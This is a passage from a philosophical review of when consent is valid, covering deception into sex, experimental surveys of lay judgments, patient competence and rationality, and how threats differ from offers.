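2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex with her without her valid consent.

It follows that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong, whatever the lie is about.

Here, a lie counts as "deceiving someone into sex" only if it hides a deal breaker, meaning a feature of the encounter or of the other person that would make the deceived person unwilling, all things considered. A man who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation has not deceived her into sex if she wouldn't care what he thinks of the umbrella when deciding whether to have sex with him.

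Dougherty supports the first premise by arguing that the more it matters to us to control something, the more stringent our rights over it are, and that control over sex matters enormously. The main rival view is that non-consensual sex is seriously wrong because of the harm it does. Dougherty answers with the case of a carer who has sex with a comatose patient, doesn't physically injure her, and makes sure that nobody will ever find out. The carer's act is still seriously wrong, and would be even if such acts almost never came to light. Harm can make non-consensual sex worse, but the act can be seriously wrong without it.

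The second premise is the controversial one. Dougherty imagines Victoria, a hippie who makes clear that she will only sleep with someone who shares her love of nature and peace. Chloe has served in the army and likes animals "only to eat or to hunt". But she tells Victoria that she was a humanitarian worker and adores animals, and they sleep together.

Most people would say that Victoria consented, though Chloe behaved badly. But hardly anyone thinks that a woman consents to sex with an impostor whom she mistakes for her lover in the dark. Separating the two cases requires a distinction between central and peripheral features of sex. Dougherty thinks only Victoria gets to decide which are which, since nobody else is entitled to tell her which reasons for turning someone down are good ones. Even a partner's identity can be peripheral. A man in bed with his boyfriend and a third man, and equally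 willing with both, may briefly mistake one for the other without any failure of consent. If each person decides what is central for her, the natural test is whether the truth would have changed her decision, and by that test every deal breaker is central.

Dougherty then gives a non-sexual example. Aisha wants to leave her dog in the flat of a friend who loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him it is a Great Dane, he hands over the key, and he comes home to a Chihuahua. He agreed to let in a dog, but not that dog. If he had said "any dog except a Chihuahua", Aisha would obviously have had no permission. Dougherty argues that she also has none if he doesn't say this but she knows he feels that way, or if she lies in case he does.

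Finally, he offers a general account, the Intentions Thesis, which holds that the rights we waive are the rights we intend to waive. Intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy a rabid one, even if she has never thought about rabies. Dougherty concludes that a person's consent does not cover an event with any feature that she would have refused to accept.

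### Stalin's skis

The Chihuahua example is convincing where the owner has stated his condition or Aisha knows about it. The general account applies to far more cases. In the one that troubles Dougherty most, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known.

Dougherty accepts that Courtney has not validly consented. He says that Candace seems innocent only because her ignorance gives her a full excuse. If Candace had known about Stalin and kept it from Courtney, Courtney's consent would not have been valid. Whether Courtney validly consents depends on Courtney, not on what Candace knows, so her consent is invalid either way.

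Millum and Bromwich drew the opposite conclusion to Dougherty's from Miguel's vaccine trial, where an undisclosed risk invalidated his consent only if the doctor was hiding it. Their conclusion is easier to believe, because Dougherty's implies that a guest is trespassing, though with a good excuse, whenever an undiscovered fact would have changed the host's mind. The rabid puppy example doesn't help Dougherty much either, because anyone would recognise that limit without being told. The fact that someone would have refused if she had known more does not generally imply that she did not intend to permit what happened.

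Bromwich and Millum (2018) replied to Dougherty directly in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, where they accept that some lies invalidate consent. Sommers quotes their example of Riya, who makes it clear that she finds cheating unacceptable and asks Owen whether he is single. He falsely says he is, and they have sex. Bromwich and Millum think Riya's consent is invalid because Owen interfered with a decision that was hers to make, which is also why they think Miguel's is invalid. They therefore agree with Dougherty about Chloe and can still say that Candace may store the skis.

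Bromwich and Millum's account is harder to accept when somebody else tells the lie. Suppose a mutual friend, without Chloe's knowledge, tells Victoria that Chloe is a pacifist. Chloe has not interfered with anything, so on their account Victoria's consent seems valid, even though she has slept with exactly the sort of person she wanted to avoid. Dougherty can say that Chloe lacked consent but was blameless. Bromwich and Millum could say that Victoria's complaint is against the friend, which is reasonable, but she may want to say more than that.

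### Strong and weak deal breakers

Manson (2017), in *How not to think about deceptive sex*, rejects Dougherty's conclusion and denies that a hidden deal breaker always invalidates consent. According to Sommers, he distinguishes "fantastically strong" deal breakers, such as the partner being an impostor, from weak ones, such as the partner's occupation, and thinks only the strong ones invalidate consent.

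Ranking the features of an encounter by how strongly the person feels about them meets one of Dougherty's challenges. He doubted that anyone could find a principled way to rank them by their importance to her, other than by asking whether they were decisive. But strength of feeling doesn't usually determine whether a refusal counts. Someone who is slightly reluctant and says no has refused as completely as someone who is horrified, just as Ruth may refuse on a whim to lend Omar a novel. If a weak reason is enough to withhold permission, it is hard to see why permission obtained by lying to get around that reason should be valid.

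Strength works better as a measure of how badly the liar has behaved, and here Dougherty's first premise is vulnerable. He suggests that deceiving someone into sex is "in the same moral ballpark" as sex with an unconscious person, and speculates that victims of lies feel less violated only because they have accepted the Lenient Thesis. But by his own account, how serious it is to violate a right depends on how much the control it protects matters to people. Victoria may care far more that nobody has sex with her while she is unconscious than that nobody lies to her about liking animals. So Chloe could lack valid consent and still have done something much less serious than the carer did. *Consent and Deception* (2017) also defends ranking deceptions by their seriousness, in sex and elsewhere, and adds that a seriously wrong deception may be wrong partly for reasons other than its effect on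 consent.

### Consent to something else

We can keep part of the old legal distinction without a fixed list of what matters in sex. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, argue that in some cases of deception the victim's consent is valid, but it is consent to a different act. A man who secretly removes his condom is doing something his partner never agreed to, but if he had only told her a white lie, he would be doing what she agreed to. Shared conventions about what words mean help to determine what the agreement covered, much as they determined whether Vincent had agreed to the bigger biopsy needle.

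This explains impersonation without relying on how strongly the victim feels about it. It also explains the Chihuahua case, at least if the owner has said which dogs he will allow. It works less well when the lie concerns something that nobody would count as part of the act. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that insurance will pay for an operation, knowing that it won't and that the patient would otherwise refuse. The surgeon still performs the operation the patient agreed to. Bromwich and Millum's explanation fits better here, since on their view the surgeon cannot rely on an agreement that he got by taking over the patient's decision. The two explanations are compatible, and together they cover most of the cases without implying that Candace is trespassing.

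### What people think about lies

Philosophers often write as if everyone agreed that fraud invalidates consent. Sommers tested this by giving American adults short stories online and asking whether the deceived person had consented, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). In every story, the liar knows that the other person would refuse if they knew the truth.

| What the lie was about | Participants | Average consent rating |
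|---|---|---|
| What the police were searching a flat for | 58 | 82 |
| Whether a man was married, before sex | 100 | 77 |
| Whether a house for sale had termites | 48 | 73 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether insurance would cover surgery | 97 | 67 |
| Whether a man had HIV, before sex that infected his partner | 52 | 49 |

Participants still disapproved of the liars, giving the married man 85 out of 100 for wrongness and 13 for likeability. Sommers repeated five of the stories, covering sex, surgery, searches, research and contracts, with a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Most of them again judged that the deceived person had consented.

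Participants did not count every yes as consent, either. In another experiment, 111 people read about either a man who lied about being married or one who threatened to spread a woman's embarrassing secret unless she slept with him. The average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

The kind of lie also made a difference. Sommers gave 152 people one of three stories about sex. The average rating was 79 when the man lied about being married and 46 when he lied about having HIV, but only 26 when he pretended to be his own twin brother. This could be because people care more about who their partner is, as Manson's view would suggest, or because sex with a different partner is a different act.

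To separate these explanations, Sommers ran a larger experiment with 604 people. In one story, Brett volunteers to be examined in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. Some participants read that the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything new, while others read that the professor promised to examine Brett's abdomen and then examined his ears. Participants thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but they still saw more consent in that version than in the other. The pattern was the same in stories about a purchase and a tattoo.

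These results look much like the old distinction between the act and its surroundings, but calling a fact "essential" explains little if people call it essential because it affects consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for a separate measure in how people describe actions. A test using the word "by", as in "she woke him by opening the curtains", predicted people's judgments about consent, but a test of what someone was "basically doing" did not.

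### Judgments about validity or about a word?

Participants may have been using "consent" to mean that someone willingly said yes. The threat experiment is evidence against theView that they count any yes as consent, but they might still use the word for any yes that nobody forced. That would leave open whether such a yes releases the other person from a duty.

Sommers tried to answer this question with a story about Sophia, who is having surgery on her left ankle and could also have a bunion removed from her right foot. She wants the bunion removed only if her insurance will pay, and it won't. In one version, the surgeon tells her this, she refuses, and he removes the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies and says it will pay, and she agrees. Among 101 participants, the average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Participants also agreed less strongly after the lie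 that the surgeon should be punished for operating against her wishes, with an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 after the refusal.

Sommers rightly concludes that people give moral weight to a yes obtained by lying. But valid consent would have released the surgeon from his duty not to operate, and people still thought, on average, that he should be punished for operating (a score of 5.0). When Sommers defined battery as intentionally touching someone without authorisation, 60% of those who read about the lie said the surgeon had committed it. People seem to have thought that operating after the lie was less wrong than ignoring a refusal, but still not permissible. In another experiment, participants mostly disagreed that the married man should be punished for the sex (3.1 on the same scale), so at least some of them probably thought he had real permission.

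Even if people do mean that the consent is valid, they could be wrong. Sommers says that survey data cannot settle what the law should be, and criticises the popular view for applying one standard to everybody. Brett cares more about being useful than about which part of him the professor examines, so a rule that protects only his choice about which part is examined does not protect what matters more to him.

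The findings still weaken one of Dougherty's arguments. He distrusts popular intuitions about sexual lies because he thinks they are left over from moralistic attitudes to sex, and he tests them against firmer convictions about cases involving dogs and flats. But Sommers's participants were about as tolerant of lies in cases involving termites and police searches, so moralism about sex can't be the whole explanation. The convictions Dougherty appeals to may also be less widely shared than he assumes.

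One participant wrote that he had had a similar experience with a doctor who told him his insurance covered a procedure when it didn't. He was angry and thought he might have grounds to sue, but he believed he had consented of his own free will. Sommers worries that people who think this way will not pursue claims they are entitled to make. On Bromwich and Millum's account, he could be right that he agreed to the procedure but wrong that this gave the doctor permission.

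## How rational must the person be?

A toddler will agree to an injection if the nurse is holding a sticker. A delirious patient may agree to an operation while believing that the ward is a ship, and someone coming round from sedation will nod at almost anything. Nobody has lied to these people or hidden anything from them, but their yes gives no one permission. They lack competence, the mental ability to make the decision for themselves. (Doctors and lawyers often call it "capacity".)

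Valid consent can't require perfect rationality, because then nobody could consent to anything. Sensible adults misjudge small risks, forget much of what the doctor said, and choose a surgeon because he seems nice. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) point out that nobody is completely autonomous, and hold that everyone above a certain threshold has the same right to decide. On this view, a patient who understands the odds just well enough to meet the threshold has as much right to refuse an operation as a statistician does.

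If the threshold for rationality is too high, people lose authority over decisions that others ought to respect, as Pugh (2020) explains in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*. If it is too low, doctors defer to harmful choices that don't express anyone's self-government. A reasonable middle position is to require approximate rationality, which means reasoning well enough to connect the main facts with one's own values, without having to reach the best choice. For example, a keen hill walker with a bad knee is approximately rational if she can see that surgery might get her back on the hills, that it might instead make the knee worse, and that the decision depends on how much she minds giving up walking.

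Even this modest standard is ambiguous. Valid consent might require the ability to reason, the use of that ability on this occasion, or a reasonable choice. Suppose a man signs the form for knee surgery in ten seconds because he wants his lunch. He is able to reason about the operation but hasn't done so, and surgery may still be a reasonable choice for him.

### Unreasonable choices

Hardly anyone thinks a choice must be good to be valid. If only sensible choices were valid, a patient would have little more than the right to agree with her doctor. DeGrazia and Millum quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote that "[t]here must be a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly".

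Some writers think that a sufficiently irrational choice shows that the patient isn't competent to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* contrasts two cases. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. Theories based only on how she reached her decision can accept her refusal, as long as it follows from reasons she recognises as her own. In the other, a depressed patient refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of an irrational fear of it, although it has helped him before. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argue that he may fully understand his situation and still be incompetent to refuse, because the refusal itself is so irrational.

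Both patients refuse a treatment that would work, for reasons most people would reject. If we treat them differently, it is probably because the religious patient's refusal expresses what she cares about most, while the depressed patient's fear gets in the way of what he wants. That difference lies in how they reached their decisions, so we can explain it without judging what they decided or making the more radical claim that any bad choice is a sign of incompetence.

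English law seems inconsistent about how rational a patient must be. Pugh quotes Lord Donaldson's ruling that a competent patient may choose for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". But the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a patient to be able to weigh the relevant information. In one case under the Act, a judge found that a woman with anorexia could not refuse treatment because her fear of gaining weight left her "incapable of weighing the advantages and disadvantages of eating".

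As Pugh says, the two rules are consistent. A person who can't be bothered to weigh the information may still refuse, but only if they are able to weigh it. An assessor can find it hard to tell whether someone is unable to weigh the information or can't be bothered to.

### Should consent rest on rational beliefs?

In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), Savulescu and Momeyer proposed that patients should reason well about the facts, even if they then choose badly. A smoker who knows that cigarettes may kill him and lights one anyway has rational beliefs, though his choice may be irrational. Savulescu and Momeyer are concerned about people like the smoker who thinks cigarettes are harmless because his grandfather smoked until he was ninety.

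They argue that informing patients is important because it helps them hold true beliefs about their options, which in turn helps them run their own lives. But a patient who reasons badly can hear all the right information and still end up with false beliefs. So if doctors should inform patients, they should also help them reason.

Savulescu and Momeyer apply this to Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions. According to Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, Savulescu and Momeyer argue that this belief is irrational because Witnesses read the Bible too literally, ignore evidence about its history, and contradict the belief by drinking Christ's "blood" at communion. Bock replies that Witnesses, like many Protestants, regard the wine as only a symbol, so there is no contradiction.

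Bock is less convincing about evidence. He doubts that anything short of a message from God or the afterlife could change a Witness's mind, but Savulescu and Momeyer object to exactly this kind of belief, which no ordinary evidence could change. His point that everyone takes a great deal on authority is stronger. Most patients have never tested their basic beliefs against the best opposing arguments, and if consent required this, few people could give it. He admits that a religion is not rational if it punishes its members for discussing their beliefs with outsiders.

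Bock also asks who would judge which beliefs are rational. He cites Kate McMahon-Parkes's argument that doctors are not qualified to assess religious beliefs, and he worries that any test would impose the majority's worldview on everyone else. He concludes that patients need only be competent.

This is a good objection to a rule that would let doctors disregard patients with irrational beliefs. It is weaker against Savulescu and Momeyer's view that doctors should help patients deliberate and not "abandon their patients to irrationality". A doctor can ask a Witness whether she knows how other Christians read the passages about blood, and then respect her refusal.

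Besides, the Witness is refusing treatment, not consenting to it, so the doctor still has his duty not to treat her without permission. In the case of the trapped refugee, Dougherty thought that an effective refusal takes less understanding than effective consent. It may take less rationality too.

When a patient does consent, whether she was helped to reason can affect whether her consent is valid. Suppose a surgeon warns a patient that one person in ten has a stroke during an operation. She says she will be fine because the last patient had the stroke, and the surgeon lets her sign the consent form without correcting her. If he had a duty to correct her, and she signed because of the mistake, Dougherty's Facilitative Duty Principle implies that he can't rely on her signature. She can reason, and a minute's help would have been enough. But her consent would be invalid because the surgeon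 failed to correct her, so a patient who reasoned just as badly but kept her reasoning to herself might still consent validly.

### Having the ability and using it

*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) tested whether people think consent requires using reason or only being able to. In the first experiment, some participants read about Marvin, whose doctor offers him surgery for a painful ankle. In one version, Marvin is an adult capable of thinking the decision through, and he says yes after carefully considering the pros and cons and what he really wants. In another, he is just as capable but says yes without thinking about it at all. In the third, he is incapable of thinking it through. Other participants read similar stories about sex after a date or a police search of someone's home. Everyone then rated statements such as "Marvin's 'yes'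 didn't count as consent". The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more valid consent.

The second experiment gave the thoughtless Marvin a specific failing. He acted on impulse, gave in to friends, didn't bother to find out the facts, or followed a superstition. The story also said that surgery was wrong for him and that he would have refused if he had decided properly. In a third experiment, a hospital patient named Jessica let Sam sell her precious diamond bracelet. She was on powerful medication in the version where she was incapable of deciding, and was taking only ibuprofen and antibiotics in the other two.

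| Experiment | Participants | Able, and thought it through | Able, but didn't think | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search | 364 | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with a specific failing | 384 | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet | 153 | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first two experiments, participants thought that consent was about as valid when a person could have thought the decision through but didn't as when he did. They rated consent as less valid when the person was unable to think it through. Participants in the first experiment could tell a good decision from a bad one, and were less inclined to say that the thoughtless person had made the right choice (4.19, compared with 5.05 for the careful one), but they didn't think that this affected his consent.

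The results are less clear than this suggests. Participants leaned towards saying that even the Marvin who couldn't reason had consented, rating him above 4, the midpoint of the scale. They rated only the heavily medicated Jessica clearly below the midpoint. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers think this is because her story gave a concrete cause for her condition, which affected all her thinking. They also say the second experiment gave only weak evidence that thoughtlessness made no difference. Many people failed the attention checks, including 143 of the 303 recruited for the bracelet study.

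In that study, thoughtlessness did lower the score, from 5.84 to 4.80. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants didn't quite believe the story. It described Jessica as equally lucid in both versions, but people rated her ability to decide rationally at 4.96 when she didn't think and 5.88 when she did. One participant wrote that she obviously wasn't in her right mind, whatever the story said. The inference is natural, since in ordinary life we often judge people's ability to reason by whether they use it.

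The bracelet story also tested whether people thought Jessica's permission allowed ownership to pass to a buyer. Sam sells the bracelet online to Melanie, who knows nothing about how he got permission. Asked who now owned it, 81% of participants chose Melanie when Jessica had thought her decision through, 57% when she hadn't, and 21% when she was too drugged to decide. On a scale where 7 meant that selling the bracelet was clearly permissible, Sam scored 4.14 when Jessica had thought about it and 2.43 when she hadn't. Many participants therefore thought that Sam was wrong to act on Jessica's careless consent, but that Melanie still became the owner.

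This fits the distinction between lifting a duty and making an act right. It may also help explain why Sommers's earlier participants were so tolerant of lies. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that a deceived person still seems fully able to reason, even though the lie leads her to the wrong choice.

There are good reasons to require only the ability to reason. If consent required using that ability, a man who signed a consent form with little thought could accuse his surgeon of battery, even though the surgeon had explained everything and couldn't have known this. DeGrazia and Millum require only that a person decided, or could have decided, in light of her values. But she must have the ability when she decides. They doubt that an adult acts autonomously when heavily drugged or furiously angry, even if she is sensible the rest of the time.

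### The four abilities

In the United States, the usual way of assessing competence is the "four abilities" model of Paul Appelbaum, Thomas Grisso and their colleagues, who based it on American law and clinical experience. A patient is competent if he can:

- communicate a choice
- understand the relevant information
- appreciate his situation and what each option would mean for him
- reason about the options

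Appreciation is the least obvious of these. A man with a blocked artery might explain heart disease well and still insist that the scan belongs to somebody else. He understands the facts but doesn't see that they apply to him. Reasoning includes comparing risks and benefits, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says discussions often leave it vague, probably because most patients would count as incompetent under a high standard.

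British law uses a similar test. According to Lillehammer's *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, the patient must be able to understand the information, retain it, weigh it, and communicate a decision. Retaining it is a particular problem for people with dementia.

Doctors assess these abilities for one decision at a time, because a patient may be competent to make one decision but not another. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of someone who can decide what to wear today but can't plan for retirement. Doctors once relied on general tests of mental state, such as asking a patient where he is or having him count backwards from 100 in sevens, but a patient can fail at subtraction and still know whether he wants a hearing aid.

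The model leaves out the patient's values. The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues gave anorexia patients the standard interview based on the four abilities, then asked them why they wanted to refuse treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients who were competent by the interview's standard often gave reasons that reflected an extreme concern about fatness, which Tan attributes to the illness. The interview does not cover such reasons. Similar doubts arise about depressed patients who can list the risks of a treatment but may be too low to care about them.

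In *Deciding for Others*, a standard work on competence, Buchanan and Brock add that a patient needs a reasonably stable set of values. This would exclude someone who wants something different every hour, but not a patient with anorexia who steadily values thinness. We also can't dismiss every value that an illness has caused. A heart attack may lead a banker to give up his career for his family, and nobody thinks he is incompetent to resign. The problem in anorexia seems to be that one concern crowds out everything else the patient cares about, and she can often see this herself when she is better. To test for that, doctors would have to ask patients about their reasons, and they might mistake unusual values for sick ones.

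### Should the standard rise with the risk?

Buchanan and Brock argue that the more harm a choice is likely to do the patient, the more ability she needs to be competent to make it, and the more certain others should be that she has that ability. On this "sliding scale", a confused patient might be competent to accept a plaster but not to refuse an operation that would save her life.

The obvious objection is that danger doesn't make a decision harder to make. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, compare making decisions with juggling. A juggler who can manage three balls may be unable to manage four because she keeps dropping them, not because four are more dangerous.

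They then imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has acute appendicitis. She wants surgery because she understands that it will probably save her life. Her doctors also offer an extra X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. To decide about the X-ray, she would have to weigh a small chance of catching a mistake against a tiny increase in her risk of cancer and what she would have to pay under her insurance. She can't follow this, but she says yes because an X-ray sounds like a good idea. Because refusing the surgery could kill her, the sliding scale may find her incompetent to decide about it but competent to decide about the X-ray, which seems the wrong way round.

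A defender of the scale can say that she is competent to accept the surgery, because accepting it is safe, but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock do think that a patient's competence can differ in this way. Bromwich and Millum find this very odd. If only one of her answers counts, it is hard to see how the decision is hers.

Buchanan and Brock's supporters reply that accepting and refusing are different decisions because their risks differ. If the patient accepts the surgery without quite understanding it, she will probably recover, but if she refuses it without quite understanding it, she may die. This reply is more plausible as a demand for greater certainty that she understands. A doctor who is unsure has good reason to question her further when she refuses. On this reading, her ability is the same whether she accepts or refuses, and the doctor is only taking more care to avoid the worse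 mistake.

But this works only while the doctor is unsure how well she understands. If he knows exactly, the scale still implies that the same understanding is enough for her to consent but not enough for her to refuse, and uncertainty can't explain why. It may still be right to act on her consent and not on her refusal, but the reason would have to be something other than her ability to decide.

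### Permission and protection

Bromwich and Millum offer such a reason. They argue that what we call competence is two rights. One is the power to lift other people's duties by consenting. The other is a claim against paternalism, which means others overriding or bypassing a person's decision for her own good. Bromwich and Millum reject the general assumption among philosophers that the same abilities give someone both rights.

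Their main example is Medhi, who has moderate dementia and leukaemia. He could join an early trial that would add an experimental drug to his usual chemotherapy. The trial's main purpose is to find out what the drug does to the body, but however often people explain this, Medhi remains convinced that it will cure him. He also can't remember the risks. It seems reasonable that he should not decide alone.

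Medhi has also given blood for years, and he is proud of helping others. He knows that a nurse will put a needle in his arm and take blood for other patients. This time the nurse says he could give plasma instead, and he can't hold on to the difference long enough to compare the two. He just wants to give blood. According to Bromwich and Millum, the four-abilities model implies that somebody else must authorise the donation, and they think this is plainly wrong.

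The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a more generous view, arguing that people with dementia often retain the capacity to value things. A person who values helping others not only wants to help but thinks she is right to want to, would think less of herself if she stopped, and cares about the help itself and not just about how it makes her feel. Medhi can value in this sense, so Jaworska's view would allow him to give blood, but it also seems to allow him to decide about the trial.

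Bromwich and Millum agree with Jaworska about the power to consent. They think people have this power because it is good for them to direct their lives by their own values, and consenting is one way to do so. Anyone who can value things can get at least some of this good. A toddler can't yet value things in this sense, so taking away her noisy drum frustrates her but doesn't prevent her from living by her values.

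They argue that protection from paternalism needs a different basis, because the good of deciding for oneself is only one part of a person's welfare. A paternalist can agree that making his own choice is good for Medhi and still conclude that the trial would do him more harm than good. To answer the paternalist, a person must be able to say that the harm is her own responsibility. A lifeguard should rescue a struggling swimmer even if the swimmer knew the risks. But if the swimmer understands the danger and freely refuses help, she has accepted what may happen, and others should normally stop treating the danger to her as a reason to interfere.

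To be responsible in this way, a person must have values and be able to understand the relevant facts, see how they apply to her, and reason from her values to a decision. These abilities are close to the standard four, which Bromwich and Millum in effect require for the second right rather than the first.

Medhi can therefore permit the nurse to take his blood, and nobody has a good reason to stop him. But he lacks a claim against paternalism, so others may keep him out of the trial. Similarly, a shopkeeper can sell an eight-year-old a toy for $10.99, but should not let her spend her own savings on an $8,000 gaming system.

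The case of Donna and Henry Rayhons, a real couple from Iowa, is more difficult. They married late in life, and Donna soon developed Alzheimer's disease and moved into a nursing home. She was always pleased to see Henry, who said that she still enjoyed sex and sometimes asked for it. The home's doctor decided that she could no longer consent to sex. Another resident reported that the couple had had sex. Henry denied it, but prosecutors charged him with sexual abuse. The court acquitted him because the prosecution could not prove that the sex had taken place.

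Based on press reports, Bromwich and Millum think Donna may still have been able to value her marriage, since her affection for Henry was steady and suited to the occasion. If so, she could have given valid consent. But she probably could not take responsibility for her decisions, so what her carers should have allowed depended on what was good for her. If intimacy made her happy, they should probably have left the couple alone. If it left her distressed for hours, Henry should have declined it, and the staff could have stepped in if he didn't.

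The distinction also explains how a patient's consent can be valid even when doctors may override her refusal. In England and Wales, a fourteen-year-old who is mature enough can consent to having her appendix out, but if it has ruptured and she refuses, doctors may operate anyway. Bromwich and Millum say she has the power to consent but no claim against paternalism. Nobody has a paternalistic reason to stop her accepting the operation, but there is a very strong one for overriding her refusal. The sliding scale gives much the same verdict, but here the risk affects whether others may interfere, not how able she is.

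Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to consent is valuable even if others may override it, because people need it to give permission as well as to refuse it. Without it, Medhi could not let a nurse take his blood, and Donna could not let her husband touch her. Carers who do interfere must also consider how much making their own decisions matters to such people.

Another worry is that such a low bar would let some older children validly consent to sex with adults. Bromwich and Millum answer that competence is only one condition of valid consent, that adults get children to agree through grooming and manipulation, and that such sex is wrong anyway because it exploits and harms the child. All of that is true, but many people would say that a child lacks the power to permit sex with an adult.

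The blood donation case is weaker evidence against a single standard than Bromwich and Millum suggest. Medhi can't compare blood with plasma, but he may not need to, since little is at stake and he isn't giving blood for his own benefit. Someone who believes in a single standard could say that he understands enough to consent to giving blood but not enough to consent to the trial. The fourteen-year-old's case is better evidence, because she understands the same facts whether she says yes or no.

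Medhi's trial is also a problem for their view. They say that he has the capacity to give valid consent to the trial, and that others may stop him for his own good. Suppose nobody does, and a researcher injects him with the drug. If his consent is valid, the researcher has perhaps taken advantage of him, but has not injected him without permission. Yet Medhi said yes because he thought the drug would cure him, and no one could get him to see that it probably wouldn't. On Dougherty's account, the researcher can't rely on that yes, because he knows that Medhi was in no position to make the choice.

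Bromwich and Millum reach their answer by assuming, as they did about Miguel's vaccine trial, that a person need only understand what he is permitting. They say that the distinction between the two rights does not depend on this assumption. One could accept the distinction and still require people to understand more before they consent to something as dangerous as an experimental drug. Medhi could then validly consent to giving blood but not to the trial.

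## When does pressure invalidate consent?

A robber points a gun at a woman and demands her money or her life. A surgeon tells another woman that she will die unless he removes her appendix. Each woman has only one option she can accept, and each takes it. Both may be competent and well informed. Yet the patient's consent permits the surgeon to operate, while the victim's gives the robber no right to the money. The victim's consent is invalid because it isn't voluntary. It is harder to explain why the patient's consent is voluntary, since she is under just as much pressure.

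The robber's victim may weigh her options as calmly as the patient does and choose what anyone would choose. This is a problem for the natural explanation that the robber invalidates her consent by overpowering her will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that Aquinas did not think fear of a threat made an act involuntary. Hobbes agreed, and held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid". Few philosophers now accept Hobbes's conclusion, but it is hard to deny that the victim chooses.

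Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, tests the explanation with a man who wants to get into a nightclub's VIP area. In one version, he tells the owner that unless she lets him in, he will stop coming to the club, which would cost her $1,000. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours, which would cost her the same. The club is short of money, so she lets him in both times. Her choice is equally voluntary in both versions, in the ordinary sense, but she validly consents only in the first.

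Wrongfully removing one of a person's options doesn't always invalidate her consent. Such a wrong may explain the difference between the robber's victim, who was entitled to keep both her money and her life, and the patient, whom nobody wronged by giving her appendicitis. But a patient who needs surgery because somebody shot her can still validly consent to it, even though the shooter wrongfully took away her option of staying well without an operation.

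Renzo describes a more awkward case. A son tries to take money from his father's car, which leads to an accident that injures the father. The father will lose his hand unless he lets his son amputate a finger. He can validly consent to this, even though his son put him in that position. Renzo argues that this is because the son, unlike someone who makes a threat, did not create the choice in order to control his father's deliberation.

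Dougherty's cases count against that explanation. In one of them, a man with a violent temper knows that he will lose control and smash another man's glasses unless he pinches him. He warns the other man out of concern, not to get the pinch. The other man agrees to be pinched, but his consent is surely invalid. This case may differ from the amputation because of what would follow a refusal. The son would do nothing more to his father, who would lose his hand because of an injury he already has, but the angry man would smash the glasses himself.

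### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) shaped the modern debate. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that an act will have unwelcome consequences, so that the other avoids the act partly for that reason. But a shopkeeper who won't hand over bread without payment also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. To separate threats from ordinary offers, Nozick compared each proposal with a baseline, which is how things would go without it. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. For example, a surgeon who proposes to treat a patient's appendicitis is making an offer, because refusing leaves her with the illness she already had.

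Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a man every day proposes to skip today's beating if the man does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal would prefer. Michael Gorr thought that people's preferences should always determine the baseline, but most customers would prefer free electricity, and a company doesn't coerce them by cutting off those who won't pay.

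Alan Wertheimer, whose *Coercion* (1987) remains the standard work, uses a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal coerces someone if she has no reasonable choice but to give in and refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually because the other person would violate her rights.

A case from Dougherty's article on informed consent shows why the baseline for telling threats from offers should be moral. A police officer has unjustly arrested a protester and tells her she will go to prison unless she takes part in a research study. He is threatening her, because she is entitled to go home. If the baseline were what usually happens, his proposal would count as an offer in a country where the police always imprison protesters. Now suppose instead that a court had fairly convicted her of a serious crime, and the state proposed a shorter sentence if she joined the study. That would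 be an offer, because refusing would leave her with the sentence she already had. An account based on her will can't easily separate these cases, because prison may frighten her equally in both.

Wertheimer's test has trouble when carrying out a threat would not violate the rights of the person threatened. Dougherty imagines a terrorist who will blow up part of a distant city unless a farmer lets the terrorist pinch him. The explosion would not violate the farmer's own rights, but his consent to the pinch is clearly invalid. Blackmail can raise a similar problem. In one of Sommers's experiments, participants saw little consent when a man threatened to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret unless she slept with him, and they might well have said the same even if revealing it would not have violated her rights.

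Dougherty therefore looks at the connection between the refusal and the penalty. According to his Complaint Principle, consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and if she has a legitimate complaint about how this changes her incentives. The farmer can complain that the terrorist has made other people's lives depend on his answer. Complaints about anything else don't invalidate consent. The club owner's husband may humiliate her by threatening to stay away unless she lets him into the VIP area. He has then wronged her, but her consent to letting him in is still valid.

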